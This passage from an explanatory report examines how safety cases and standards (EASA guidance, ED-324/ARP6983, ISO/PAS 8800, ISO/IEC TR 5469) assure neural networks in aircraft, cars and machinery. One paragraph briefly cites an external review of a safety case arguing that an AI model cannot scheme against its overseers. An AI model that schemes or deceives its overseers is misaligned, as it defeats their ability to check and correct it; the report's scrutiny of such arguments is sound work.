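According to Diemert and colleagues, Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce the worked examples of several numerical methods. Graydon and Holloway had little success, or found the results implausible, and concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone uses them to approve a critical system. The 19 practitioners whom Diemert's team interviewed were also wary of numbers and mostly relied on peer review, defeaters and checklists. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) reports that Bloomfield and Rushby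 themselves argue that no single measurement can express confidence. Assurance 2.0 includes numerical measures, but *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that practitioners have to propose the thresholds.

### Whether assessors would agree

Without an agreed threshold, two competent teams could reach opposite verdicts on the same safety case. They may also disagree about how answering a doubt affects confidence in the case. Some experts hold that it only restores the confidence the authors had before anyone raised the doubt. Others think it makes the case stronger than before, because the case has survived a challenge.

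Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which several assessors independently judge the same safety case for a neural network, or search one for planted flaws. The closest evidence comes from studies of real cases. Greenwell, Holloway and Knight examined three industrial safety cases in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* and found a significant number of logical fallacies, which followed common themes. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found undefined terms, an incomplete main claim and unresolved defeaters in a case from the AI company Google DeepMind. That case concerned the abilities of an AI model rather than a physical system, but the same faults of argument could occur in any field.

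The two York-style cases also contain mistakes that nobody planted. Borg and colleagues relied on workshops and peer review to check the SMIRK case, but it still gives two different limits for repeated misses. In the AMLAS-RL paper, two formulas for the delivery vehicle are the wrong way round, so they require it to hit the obstacle in at least 60 percent of missions and reach the goal in at most 10 percent. The reported results follow the intended meaning, so this is probably a slip in the text, but it occurs in the part of the case that should be most exact.

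Defenders of safety cases can fairly reply that assessors must also use judgement under conventional standards, and that a written argument at least lets two teams find the claim they disagree on. But this helps only if a second team sees the case, and UL 4600 does not require the developer to show it to anyone outside the company. Koopman explained in 2021 that the developer could employ the assessor, who had to be independent and whose main job was to check that the case was complete and traceable. UL revised the requirements on independent and external assessment in the second edition a year later.

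### What would make safety cases comparable

A common standard would first have to define "safe" itself rather than leave the definition to whoever writes the safety case. For each integrity level, it should set the highest acceptable rate of each kind of dangerous failure, or a benchmark such as a careful human driver. Developers should derive the network's limits from that rate or benchmark, fix them before testing, and explain any later change in the safety case. A test of a braking system should count a collision as a failure unless the developer shows that no braking could have prevented it.

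A rule for the overall verdict is harder to write. For example, *Procedure for the Safety Assessment of an Autonomous Vehicle Using Real-World Scenarios* (2020) suggests giving a vehicle 100 points and deducting one to three for each departure from the requirements, with failure at zero. Every assessor would then apply the same rule, but a vehicle with 33 of the most serious departures could still pass with one point. A better rule would list the doubts that every safety case of a given type must resolve, with additions after each serious accident. A case that left any doubt on the list unresolved would be rejected.

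At the higher integrity levels, the assessor should come from outside the company, have access to the raw test data and be able to order further tests. Two assessors working separately would be better still, because their overlap gives a rough idea of what both have missed. Suppose one finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second assessor has found half of the first one's flaws, so if that share holds for all flaws, there are about

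$$\frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30$$

in total. The two have found 25 between them, which leaves about five. Borg and colleagues used this kind of estimate when they inspected SMIRK's requirements. It tends to be too low, since a flaw that is hard for one assessor to see is usually hard for the other as well.

The standards body could also test assessors by giving them safety cases with known flaws. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) describes a similar test of AI reviewers of scientific papers. Those models are now outdated, but the same test would work for people and for current models. SMIRK would be a convenient case to start with.

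Finally, companies should have to publish a summary of each case that gives the main claim, the limits, the measured results for each important group of pedestrians, the assumptions and the remaining doubts. A full case may contain trade secrets, but the miss rate for construction workers is unlikely to be one.

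## The draft standard and rules for aviation

Aviation regulators rely more on lists of objectives that applicants have to meet than on safety cases. An industry committee has been working on such a list for machine learning since 2019 and has not finished it. The European regulator, EASA, is still writing rules on the same subject.

### How an aircraft system gets approved

Suppose a company wants to sell a camera system that warns the pilots of small aeroplanes about nearby aircraft, which a neural network detects in the images. To install it in existing aeroplanes, the company needs a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to a design the regulator has already approved. The company first works out what could happen if the function failed. The worst effect determines the development assurance level (DAL).

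| Worst effect of a failure | DAL | Usual limit per flight hour for large aeroplanes | Within the draft standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | A | $10^{-9}$ | no |
| Hazardous, such as a few deaths | B | $10^{-7}$ | no |
| Major, such as injuries or a much heavier workload for the crew | C | $10^{-5}$ | yes |
| Minor, such as a slightly heavier workload | D | $10^{-3}$ | yes |

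The company and the regulator then agree on how the company will show that it meets the requirements. Engineers develop the software under DO-178C and the electronics under a similar standard, DO-254. The regulator usually audits the work at four stages, from the first plans to the final results, before issuing the certificate.

If the existing requirements don't fit a new technology, the regulator can add a special condition or address the gap in a document for that one project, which the FAA calls an issue paper and EASA a Certification Review Item. A published industry standard makes much of this unnecessary, but only once regulators announce that they accept it, as they did with DO-178C. The committee's draft, ED-324/ARP6983, would also need their acceptance. EASA takes part in the committee, and according to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), people in the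 field expect regulators to recognise the finished standard.

### What ED-324/ARP6983 covers

The draft applies to a "machine learning constituent", which consists of one or more trained models and the data processing they need to run, all treated by developers as a single unit. For the traffic camera, the unit would include the network and the software that crops and scales the images. This boundary is sensible because developers then have to assure both the network and the conversion of measurements into its inputs. A constituent can contain several pieces of hardware and software, or it can be one part of a larger program.

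SAE International and EUROCAE described the limits of the seventh draft to the FAA in August 2025. The draft covers airborne systems and air traffic control, and aircraft with or without a crew. Developers may use only supervised learning, and the network must not keep learning in service. Developers cannot use the standard if the hazard assessment puts the function above level C, or above the equivalent levels for ground systems. On that scale, the braking function would probably be excluded, because a pedestrian it fails to detect may die.

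The first issue also leaves out information security and human factors. Both matter for the traffic camera, because somebody could create an image to mislead the network, and a pilot who gets too many false warnings may start to ignore them. The committee is preparing separate reports on the two subjects, but these will assess concerns, which is weaker than setting objectives.

The work has taken a long time. SAE Update (2024) reported that about 40 members in person and more than 100 online discussed draft 5B at the committee's 24th plenary meeting in December 2023. SAE's first ballot closed in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. The committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication for June 2026, but it missed the June date. In early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's page, still listed ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A collection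 of worked examples, planned for the second quarter of 2026, now has a target date of June 2027. Early applicants may therefore have the objectives some months before the examples.

The document's label has also changed, from Aerospace Standard (AS) to Aerospace Recommended Practice (ARP). *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval*, written by committee members, uses the earlier name, AS6983. The change probably makes little difference to applicants, because regulators accept ARP4754, the main guideline for developing whole aircraft systems, which is also an ARP.

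### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

Some of the main ideas in EASA's guidance come from two projects it ran with the Swiss avionics company Daedalean. The first, from July 2019 to March 2020, used as its example a camera system that guides landings. The second, from July 2020 to May 2021, used a camera system that detects other aircraft.

The central idea is learning assurance. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA's definition, which covers all planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the trained model meets its requirements, generalises well enough and is robust. Conventional development assurance has the same aim for errors in requirements and code.

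The V-model does not cover data or training, so EASA and Daedalean added a second V to form a W. For the traffic camera, the steps Cima and colleagues describe would be roughly as follows.

1. Engineers derive the network's requirements from those of the whole system, for instance that it must find a light aircraft at 3 kilometres.
2. They collect and label images, and divide them into sets for training, validation and testing.
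3. Before training, they choose the performance measures, the candidate designs and the method for selecting among them.
4. They train the candidates and pick the best one without using the test set.
5. They run the chosen network on the test set, study its failures and pass the results to the safety assessment.
6. They convert the network so that it runs on the aircraft's computer.
7. They check its speed, memory use and accuracy on that computer.
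8. They check independently that the data met its requirements and that the team used it correctly throughout.

Conventional verification of the whole system follows. Much of this resembles AMLAS, the York method for safety cases, but the W covers the move from the training computer to the aircraft in more detail. ED-324 has its own version of the W. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) explain in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* that the first V in this version ends with a tested network on the training computer, and the second with a faithful copy on the aircraft.

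The order of the steps prevents a team from picking whichever performance measure makes the network look best, because the team has to choose the measure in step 3, before it sees the results. But the process doesn't specify how good the results have to be.

### Three objectives without a pass mark

EASA's concept papers set out the process as numbered objectives. The second issue, from March 2024, is 283 pages long, but it leaves the applicant to choose the numerical values in important objectives.

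Under objectives DM-07 and DM-08, the applicant must define quality requirements for the data, including completeness, accuracy and correct labelling, and then verify the data against them. Since the applicant writes the requirements, one company could propose to accept one wrong label in 100, while another could propose one in 10,000.

Under Objective LM-04, applicants should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds. They typically combine tests on varied and difficult data with theoretical analysis. The objective does not specify how small the bounds must be, and even after EASA's MLEAP project, the bounds available for large networks are far too loose for a typical safety target.

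The objectives for the second V are more exact. The version on the aircraft has to preserve the behaviour of the trained network, even though the two computers may round numbers differently. Valot and colleagues, from Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA, propose a way to show this. Suppose the network estimates the distance to another aircraft. Let $d(x)$ be the true distance for image $x$, $f(x)$ the trained network's estimate and $g(x)$ the estimate on board. Then

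$$|g(x) - d(x)| \le |f(x) - d(x)| + |g(x) - f(x)|$$

If the designer allows an error of 100 metres and the trained network's worst error on the test set is 80 metres, the output of the version on board may differ from the trained network's by up to 20 metres. If the worst error is already 100 metres, the outputs have to match exactly.

To keep the difference small, engineers can describe the network at four levels of detail. The first contains only the mathematical formulas. The second adds the number formats, such as whole numbers from −128 to 127, and what happens when a result falls outside them. The third fixes the order of every addition and multiplication, and the fourth assigns each operation to particular hardware, so that the outputs can agree to the last bit. Each level is harder to achieve than the last. In trials on industrial examples, Valot and colleagues found that a converted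 network could keep the required properties even with less precise numbers.

This could save applicants from repeating all their tests on the aircraft's computer, but an assessor would have to check the mathematics for each performance measure. For example, the margin that Valot and colleagues give for mean squared error can be too small, because it depends on the network's average error, in which positive and negative errors cancel. Suppose the trained network is wrong by +10 metres on one image and −10 metres on another, and the version on board is wrong by +11 and −11. The two versions differ by 1 metre on each image and the average error is zero, so the formula gives a margin of 1, but the mean squared error rises by 21, from 100 to 121.

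The designer also sets the 100-metre limit. It makes sense for limits to differ between products, because the accuracy a network needs depends on the rest of the aircraft. A camera that supplements a pilot's own lookout can miss more than one that steers the aircraft. The committee therefore expects performance limits to follow from each system's requirements. But that doesn't explain why the amount of evidence should vary. A standard could fix the confidence level for every bound, or the minimum number of independent encounters behind a claimed miss rate, without fixing the miss rate. The committee mentions no such rules in its presentation, and Valot and colleagues describe the objectives as open to interpretation. Two companies with the same target could therefore present very different amounts of data.

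### EASA's levels of AI and its proposed rules

EASA also classifies systems by the role they leave to people. At Level 0, the AI gathers and analyses information with no link to decisions. At Level 1, it assists a person. At Level 2, it makes decisions or takes actions under human oversight, and at Level 3, it operates with little or no human intervention in real time. A traffic camera that only alerts the pilot would be Level 1. If it could also steer the aircraft away from a collision while the pilot supervised, it would probably be Level 2.

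The EASA objectives that apply to a system depend on both its AI level and the danger it poses. The level does not measure danger, so a Level 1 assistant may still need development to DAL C if a wrong answer could lead a crew into serious difficulty.

EASA states that the concept paper is not yet definitive guidance, but the agency can make the paper's objectives binding on a particular project. It does this through a special condition created in April 2022, EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022). The three-page document requires the applicant to demonstrate compliance with each applicable objective of the first concept paper. EASA justified the condition by the lack of adequate specifications for explainability and ethics. Explainability here means giving developers and pilots enough understandable information about how the system reaches its results.

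EASA took a step towards permanent rules on 10 November 2025, when it published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA wants it to become a general framework that can later extend to all areas of aviation. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Public comments closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had still not published its responses by September.

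A second proposal will have to fit the general framework into the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, on subjects from aircraft design and pilot licences to drones and ground handling. EASA planned to publish this proposal in 2026. According to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, the phase of EASA's AI programme that includes the rulemaking runs until 2027.

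In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its concept paper for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), symbolic AI (which reasons with explicit rules and knowledge) and Level 3 systems, including operations where the responsible person is remote or absent. In early December, EASA still listed it as a proposal. The first issue of ED-324 does not cover reinforcement learning, and the committee's study of what would have to change is not due until June 2027. A company that trains a controller by reinforcement learning would therefore have EASA's proposed guidance but no industry standard for meeting it.

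### The FAA's approach

The FAA started from individual products. It held technical meetings with industry in 2022 and 2023 and published a roadmap for AI safety in 2024. Under the roadmap, applicants should use existing processes wherever these are adequate and agree on new methods with the FAA only where they are not. The FAA wants to begin with narrow functions of low criticality, and sees experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights as ways to gain experience. At first it will approve only what it calls "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training.

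The altitude adviser from Collins Aerospace is the main example. The FAA recorded the agreed method in an issue paper that applies to several of its minimum standards for aircraft equipment. The agreement covers how Collins may show compliance but does not approve a product.

European and American regulators both handle the first products one at a time and exclude networks that learn in service. Their strategies are therefore closer in practice than Bezzecchi and colleagues suggest by calling the European one "standards-first" and the American one "applications-first". One difference is EASA's ethics assessment, whose topics, according to Waller's slides, include unfair bias, environmental impact and the risk that pilots lose skills. The seven principles in the FAA's roadmap include no similar assessment, so a company seeking approval from both regulators would have extra work in Europe.

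Both strategies have drawbacks. EASA tells applicants early what it will expect, but it can ask for evidence that nobody yet knows how to produce well, as it does in LM-04. The FAA learns from real products, but an agreement about an altitude adviser at level D is little help in deciding how to approve a camera at level C, and it does not oblige the FAA to accept the same method from the next company.

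### PilotEye and the first certificates

PilotEye, which Daedalean developed with the American avionics company Avidyne, is a real product similar to the traffic camera in the examples above. It uses cameras and a neural network to look for other aircraft. Aerospace Testing International reports that it can detect a Cessna 172, a common light aircraft, at 2 miles (3.2 kilometres), and a small drone at a few hundred yards. Two light aircraft flying towards each other at 120 knots each would cover the 2 miles between them in about 26 seconds.

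Daedalean applied for a supplemental type certificate in December 2021. In April 2022 the FAA issued an issue paper and EASA a Certification Review Item for the project. At the time, the company aimed for certification at level C in 2023 and an upgrade in 2024 to level B, at which the system could land an aircraft by itself in an emergency. Three years later the regulators had completed two of the four audits, according to AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (2025), and the company expected certification by the end of that year.

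In October 2025, the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) reported that no regulator had yet certified safety-critical AI for civil aviation. It is unclear whether PilotEye has been certified since then. The other candidate is a runway overrun awareness and alerting system, which warns the crew if the aircraft may not stop before the end of the runway. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, writes that such a system could be approved first, ahead of traffic detection, but no certificate for one appears to be public either.

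An Avidyne representative told Aerospace Testing International that neural networks had already analysed aircraft engine data, but had not performed a critical function in real time.

PilotEye also shows why a regulator would have to rely on more than flight tests. Avidyne has flown hundreds of hours of tests, but by the rule of three, even 900 hours without a dangerous failure would support only an upper bound of one failure in 300 hours. The usual limit for a major failure in a large aeroplane is one in 100,000 hours. The company can test the network on far more encounters with recorded images, but somebody has to decide whether those images represent the traffic that pilots will meet.

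### What applicants still have to negotiate

The drafts would settle many questions that each applicant now has to argue from the beginning. Everyone would use the same vocabulary, assure the same kind of unit, and record data, training and testing in a similar order. An assessor could reject a project that used the test set to choose its network, or that had no evidence about the version installed on the aircraft. For functions at levels C and D, this is a clear improvement on standards under which every requirement must be traced to a line of code.

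The applicant and the regulator would still have to agree on the performance measures, the limits and the amount of data. Some steps between objectives are also missing. Werner and colleagues find that EASA gives limited guidance on how to get from assumptions about the whole system's operation to the evidence for a particular network, so they developed their own method for deriving operating conditions. Explainability also depends on judgement, because EASA asks for a level of explanation that suits the situation.

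If a company moves an approved network to a new processor, the earlier certification does not carry over automatically. EASA expects an analysis of which objectives the company has to meet again. That is reasonable, but two engineers could disagree about how much a new graphics chip affects.

The most important open question may be how far a designer can lower a network's assurance level by protecting the aircraft from the network's failures. EASA will not lower the level just because the network is part of a larger system, and it will not initially accept networks at levels A or B. But ASTM's F3269 allows a lower level for a network in a drone with run-time assurance. The two positions may be compatible, since the lower level in ASTM's scheme comes from independent protection, but an applicant would need EASA to agree. If EASA refused, networks would be kept out of every function whose failure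 could be catastrophic, even one with a simple and well-tested monitor.

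## Standards for road vehicles, machinery and industry at large

The draft aviation standard sets a limit that would probably exclude the braking function, but carmakers face no such limit. In December 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a Publicly Available Specification for AI in the safety-related functions of road vehicles. For industry at large, ISO/IEC published its Technical Report the same year, and a set of requirements is still in draft.

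### Three documents for one braking function

The maker of the braking function would use ISO/PAS 8800 together with the two older standards it adapts to AI. ISO 26262, first published in 2011 and revised in 2018, covers malfunctions, such as those caused by a broken chip or a programming mistake. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers functions that are inadequate even though nothing has failed, such as a camera that cannot detect a pedestrian against a low sun.

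*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) describes which standards apply to the parts of a single function. The trained network falls under ISO/PAS 8800. The function as a whole remains under ISO 26262, as do its conventional parts, including the code that crops and scales each image before the network receives it. ISO 21448 also applies if the function depends on complex sensors such as cameras or radar, so the braking function needs all three documents. ISO/PAS 8800 itself, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), gives the example of an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance and needs ISO/PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448.

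ISO 26262 also determines how much rigour a function needs. Engineers rate each hazardous event for severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4), which is how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter, and controllability (C0 to C3), which is how hard it would be for people to avoid the harm. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the table that turns these ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). When all three ratings are 1 or more, the level depends on their sum. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower gives "QM", for quality management, which means ordinary quality control is enough.

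As an illustration, braking hard for no reason might be rated S2, E4 and C3, which total 9 and give ASIL C. Failing to detect a pedestrian might be rated S3, but only E2 because such emergencies are rare, and C1 because the driver should be watching the road. These ratings total 6, so the failure more likely to kill someone gets no ASIL.

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm warn developers not to treat such a component as harmless. In their example, a network wrongly places a car on a motorway when it is on a similar road alongside, so the system offers a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The driver accepts, and the car may then leave its lane and hit something. The event is rated S2, E2 and C2, which again adds up to 6, and the analysis under ISO 26262 treats it as irrelevant to safety because the driver is responsible for using the feature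 in the right place.

ISO 21448, by contrast, requires engineers to evaluate the remaining risk of any event that could injure somebody and that the driver could not always prevent, even if the situation is rare. Abbaspour's team concludes that every AI component used for perception also needs this analysis, whatever its ASIL, and that any hazard identified this way should bring the component under ISO/PAS 8800. That seems right for the braking function too, because a maker who stopped at the ASIL would give the least attention to missed pedestrians.

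### The life cycle in ISO/PAS 8800

In *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) count 49 requirements in the nine technical clauses of ISO/PAS 8800.

1. **Planning.** Developers define the stages of the project and write a safety plan.
2. **Requirements.** They turn the car's safety requirements into measurable ones for the network, including limits on the errors that matter.
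3. **Design.** They choose the type of network and the measures around it, such as a monitor or a second sensor.
4. **Data.** They specify, collect, check and maintain the data, and analyse how gaps in it could cause harm.
5. **Testing.** They test the network alone, then with its surrounding software, and then in the car, partly by simulation.
6. **Safety analysis.** They trace the errors they find to their causes and decide what to change.
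7. **Operation.** They collect data from cars on the road, retrain the network if necessary, and get each new version approved again.

Alongside all of these, developers have to show that they can rely on their training software and other tools, and they have to build an assurance argument, which is in effect a safety case for the AI part of the car. They evaluate the argument before release and again during operation.

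The life cycle also covers cases where the network cannot meet a requirement, for instance because nobody can find enough images of children at night. Its developers then return to the team responsible for the whole car, which can restrict the operating conditions or add another kind of sensor. This is sensible, since nobody knows before training how well a network will perform.

ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the developer to set the most important limits. Its introduction says that AI has too many uses and changes too fast, so "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" for an acceptably low risk. Its section on designing thresholds and its annex of common performance metrics help a developer choose a limit but do not prescribe one. Hazard analysis is outside its scope, so a developer could complete every step and still miss a hazard that the vehicle team had overlooked. Camera systems typically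 rely on deep neural networks, but ISO describes the document as covering machine learning in general, without going into the details of such networks.

As early as 2018, Gauerhof and colleagues built an assurance argument for a pedestrian detector, drawing on work by Burton, who now chairs the ISO working group responsible for ISO/PAS 8800. According to Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, Gauerhof's team stressed that the industry had not agreed on how much evidence such an argument needed.

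Developers who set their own limits can easily make them inconsistent, as the hands-off feature shows. Abbaspour and colleagues start with the requirement that the car use several kinds of sensor to confirm that it is on a suitable road. They follow ISO/PAS 8800 to derive nine requirements from it. Under one of these, at least 99 percent of the network's classifications must be correct, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. If the network classifies the road five times a second, the minimum rate they set for its confidence score, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours. The first limit would then allow 1,800 errors, while the second allows one.

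Even the stricter limit, one error in ten hours, is far from the risk target they mention, one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, that limit allows one error every 1,000 kilometres, so to meet the target, at most one error in 1,000 may lead to an undesired event. They present the example as a proof of concept and propose tightening the requirements until the measured risk meets the target. That could work, but only for a developer with enough data to measure such a low risk.

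ISO has to convert ISO/PAS 8800 into another kind of document or withdraw it by the end of 2030. In February 2026, ISO's *New work items* (2026) listed proposals for two successors of the same type, one for definitions and one for general requirements. In March, ISO opened preliminary work on *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, which would be a full International Standard. Two weeks later, ISO listed the earlier proposal for general requirements, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, under the code for an abandoned project. The committee apparently wants to go straight to the stronger type of document, but preliminary work is the earliest stage of development.

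### A trial on battery charge

Skoglund and colleagues at the Swedish research institute RISE worked out how an independent assessor could apply ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 together. Their example is a network that estimates the charge left in an electric car's battery from its voltage, current and temperature. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment.

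A conventional monitor next to the neural network checks the battery's voltage and temperature, and blocks the network's estimate if the battery is in danger. Each measure against sensor faults listed in ISO 26262 is assigned to either the monitor or the network. Assessors can test the monitor with established methods, but the network needs further evidence under ISO/PAS 8800, for example on whether the training data is still valid as conditions change.

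To collect some of this evidence, they took a published network and corrupted its inputs by fixing single bits of the stored numbers at 0 or 1. The network expects inputs between 0 and 1. Fixing the eleventh bit of the voltage input at 1 leaves a value of 0.7 unchanged, because that bit is already 1, but turns 0.3 into 1.2. The voltage fault therefore affected the estimate only after the charge had fallen below about 44 percent, and a test on a full battery would have missed it.

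A monitor could catch the value 1.2 with a range check. A bit fixed at 0 would be harder to catch because it can turn 0.7 into almost exactly 0, a value the network accepts. These faults distorted the temperature data the most but changed the estimate the least, while voltage faults changed it the most. Engineers therefore cannot judge the danger of a faulty sensor from the size of its error alone.

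The trial is good evidence that the division of labour can work, but much weaker evidence that the design is safe. The researchers have not yet evaluated the monitor, which uses the same voltage and temperature readings as the network. One faulty voltage sensor could cause errors in both, and the network is more sensitive to voltage than to any other input. The training data covers only six discharge cycles and no charging, which is when overcharging happens. An assessor would also need to know how large an error in the estimate is acceptable, but neither the trial nor ISO/PAS 8800 provides a figure.

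### What engineers report about using it

Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld looked at whether companies use ISO/PAS 8800. For their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, with IBM as industrial partner, they interviewed 12 people from the industry and from research. They then asked six others to evaluate the aids they had designed for applying the document.

Some of the engineers had read ISO/PAS 8800 or knew of it, but their companies mostly lacked formal, company-wide arrangements for conforming to it. No law requires conformity, and companies expect the requirements to change in the next version, so early work might have to be repeated. One participant called this a "chicken and egg" problem, since the industry needs mature standards but has to supply the experience needed to develop them.

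Other complaints were about how software teams work. ISO/PAS 8800 follows the V-model, but many car companies release small changes continuously, and some write the requirements at the end. One participant thought it made no sense to write a safety case for each of thousands of updates. Each update also has to work with many combinations of older and newer hardware. The participants reported difficulties at every stage of development, so a single check before release would find many of them too late.

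The interviews provide only limited evidence about the industry as a whole. The researchers chose the first 12 participants for their expertise, and eight of them worked in Sweden. Most knew the subject in general but had no practical experience of ISO/PAS 8800. The interviews therefore cannot show what share of companies conform to it, or whether cars are safer when they do.

One participant said of the software requirements in the older standard, ISO 26262, "Nobody does that, even though everybody claims here, we are ISO 26262 compliant." If this is even partly true, a manufacturer's own declaration that it follows ISO/PAS 8800 would be worth little without an outside check.

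In the second round, the researchers asked how much of the work AI tools could do. The participants would let the tools do much of the data work, such as labelling images, but very little of the work of turning safety goals into requirements. All six rejected development without a responsible person. One said that an AI tool can produce a complete hazard analysis in which every sentence looks fine but the content is wrong. ISO/PAS 8800 offers developers little help with this because it has no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI.

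### Rules for cars that drive themselves

ISO/TS 5083, a Technical Specification published in 2025, covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems for cars that drive without supervision. One of its annexes applies ISO/PAS 8800 to these systems. The specification does not apply to the braking function while a driver is in charge of the car. Like UL 4600, it relies on the developer's own argument that the vehicle is safe.

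Binding rules come from the United Nations' World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations. Many countries approve new cars under its regulations, but the United States does not. Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers cars that keep their lane on a motorway by themselves. A working party approved a broader regulation for automated driving systems in January 2026, and the World Forum scheduled its vote for June. If adopted, the regulation could not take effect before 2027.

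The draft regulation requires the manufacturer to run a safety management system, present a safety case, pass tests on tracks and public roads, and report on the cars once they are in use. The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. This approach builds on a 2021 UN assessment method, which Skoglund and colleagues cite as a model for combining evidence from different kinds of tests.

A benchmark for the whole car improves on ISO/PAS 8800, which leaves each project to justify its own level of acceptable risk. However, an approval authority cannot tell from the benchmark how many test images a pedestrian detector needs, or how low its miss rate must be for the car to match a careful driver.

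### How ISO/IEC sort AI by technology and use

For industry at large, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 proposes a way to decide which rules should apply to an AI component. The first step is to classify the component by its technology.

- **Class I:** developers can build and review it under existing safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently.
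- **Class III:** existing standards are not enough, and nobody knows a set of methods that would be.

One product can contain components of different classes. The software library that does a network's multiplications is typically Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III. A simple formula whose parameters an engineer sets by hand can also be Class I.

The report then sorts the component by its role. The examples in this table are illustrative.

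| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in a car |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | Network that triggers emergency braking |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make its decisions | Network that reports a dirty camera |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | AI tool that writes the conventional braking code |
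| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions | AI tool that suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Network that warns drivers early, so that the car needs emergency braking less often |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | Voice control for the radio |

At level D, developers can use AI of any class, because isolation protects the safety function. At all other levels, they can use Class I under existing standards and Class II with additional requirements, but the report offers no route to approval for Class III. A network can keep learning while in use only at level D.

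This scheme is useful because it separates the difficulty of the technology from the damage it can do. The braking network is clearly A1. It belongs to Class II if additional tests, monitoring and data checks reduce the risk enough, and to Class III if they do not. But whether they do is the hardest question, and a developer must answer it before assigning a class. The report includes methods for deriving acceptance criteria but no threshold between the two classes, so a manufacturer and an assessor could assign different classes from the same evidence.

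The usage levels can also be disputed. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a model that predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread, to help operators understand the situation better. A separate, conventional system carries out the emergency shutdown, so the developers assign the model to level D, which also lets them update it while it is in use.

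A strict assessor might choose level C instead. If operators trust a wrong prediction and act too late, the plant may need its emergency shutdown more often, and ISO/IEC give this kind of indirect effect as an example of level C. The developers would then have to stop the model from learning in use and might need more evidence about the network, although the shutdown system would be the same at either level.

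### The successors to the Technical Report

TS 22440, the successor, will have one part for requirements, one for guidance and one for examples. According to DIN, the first part covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI tools that help develop safety functions. These correspond roughly to the braking network, the drone's monitor and the programming assistant.

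The committee registered the third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, in May 2024. Almost two years later, in April 2026, it was still a committee draft, the stage at which national members comment on a text before the final votes. If the committee publishes the examples in this part much later than the requirements, early users will have to decide for themselves what counts as enough additional evidence for a Class II network.

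Another project, ISO/IEC 42119-3, covers the verification and validation of AI systems in general and was still a draft at the start of 2026. Its planned subjects include formal methods and simulation, so it could extend the work of ISO/IEC 24029-2 beyond robustness. Developers would need another document to relate its methods to an integrity level.

Germany already had a cross-industry series of application rules, VDE-AR-E 2842-61, which the electrical engineering association VDE published mainly in 2021. The series describes one life cycle for autonomous systems in any industry, covering first the whole product, then the technology inside it, and then its operation after release. It comes closer in breadth to a common standard than most later documents do. But the rules are national and concentrate on process, and ISO and IEC have since started their own project.

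### The EU AI Act and machinery

*AI at work* (2021) describes a hierarchy of machinery standards. Type A standards, such as ISO 12100, apply to all machines. Type B standards each cover a single aspect of safety, and two of them, IEC 62061 and ISO 13849, deal with control systems. Type C standards each cover one kind of machine. According to *AI at work*, a 2020 ISO/IEC report on trustworthy AI offered critical functions only conventional protection, such as a light barrier that stops the machine when somebody reaches into it.

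A barrier that reliably cuts the power before anybody comes within reach can still make many machines safe, including a robot arm controlled by a neural network. It doesn't help when people have to work beside a moving machine, or when the machine moves through a field. In February 2026, ISO listed a proposed series of standards on autonomous farm machinery, beginning with machines that work the soil.

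The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products that an outside body has to assess. The Act requires the developer of such a system to manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, make human oversight possible, and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness.

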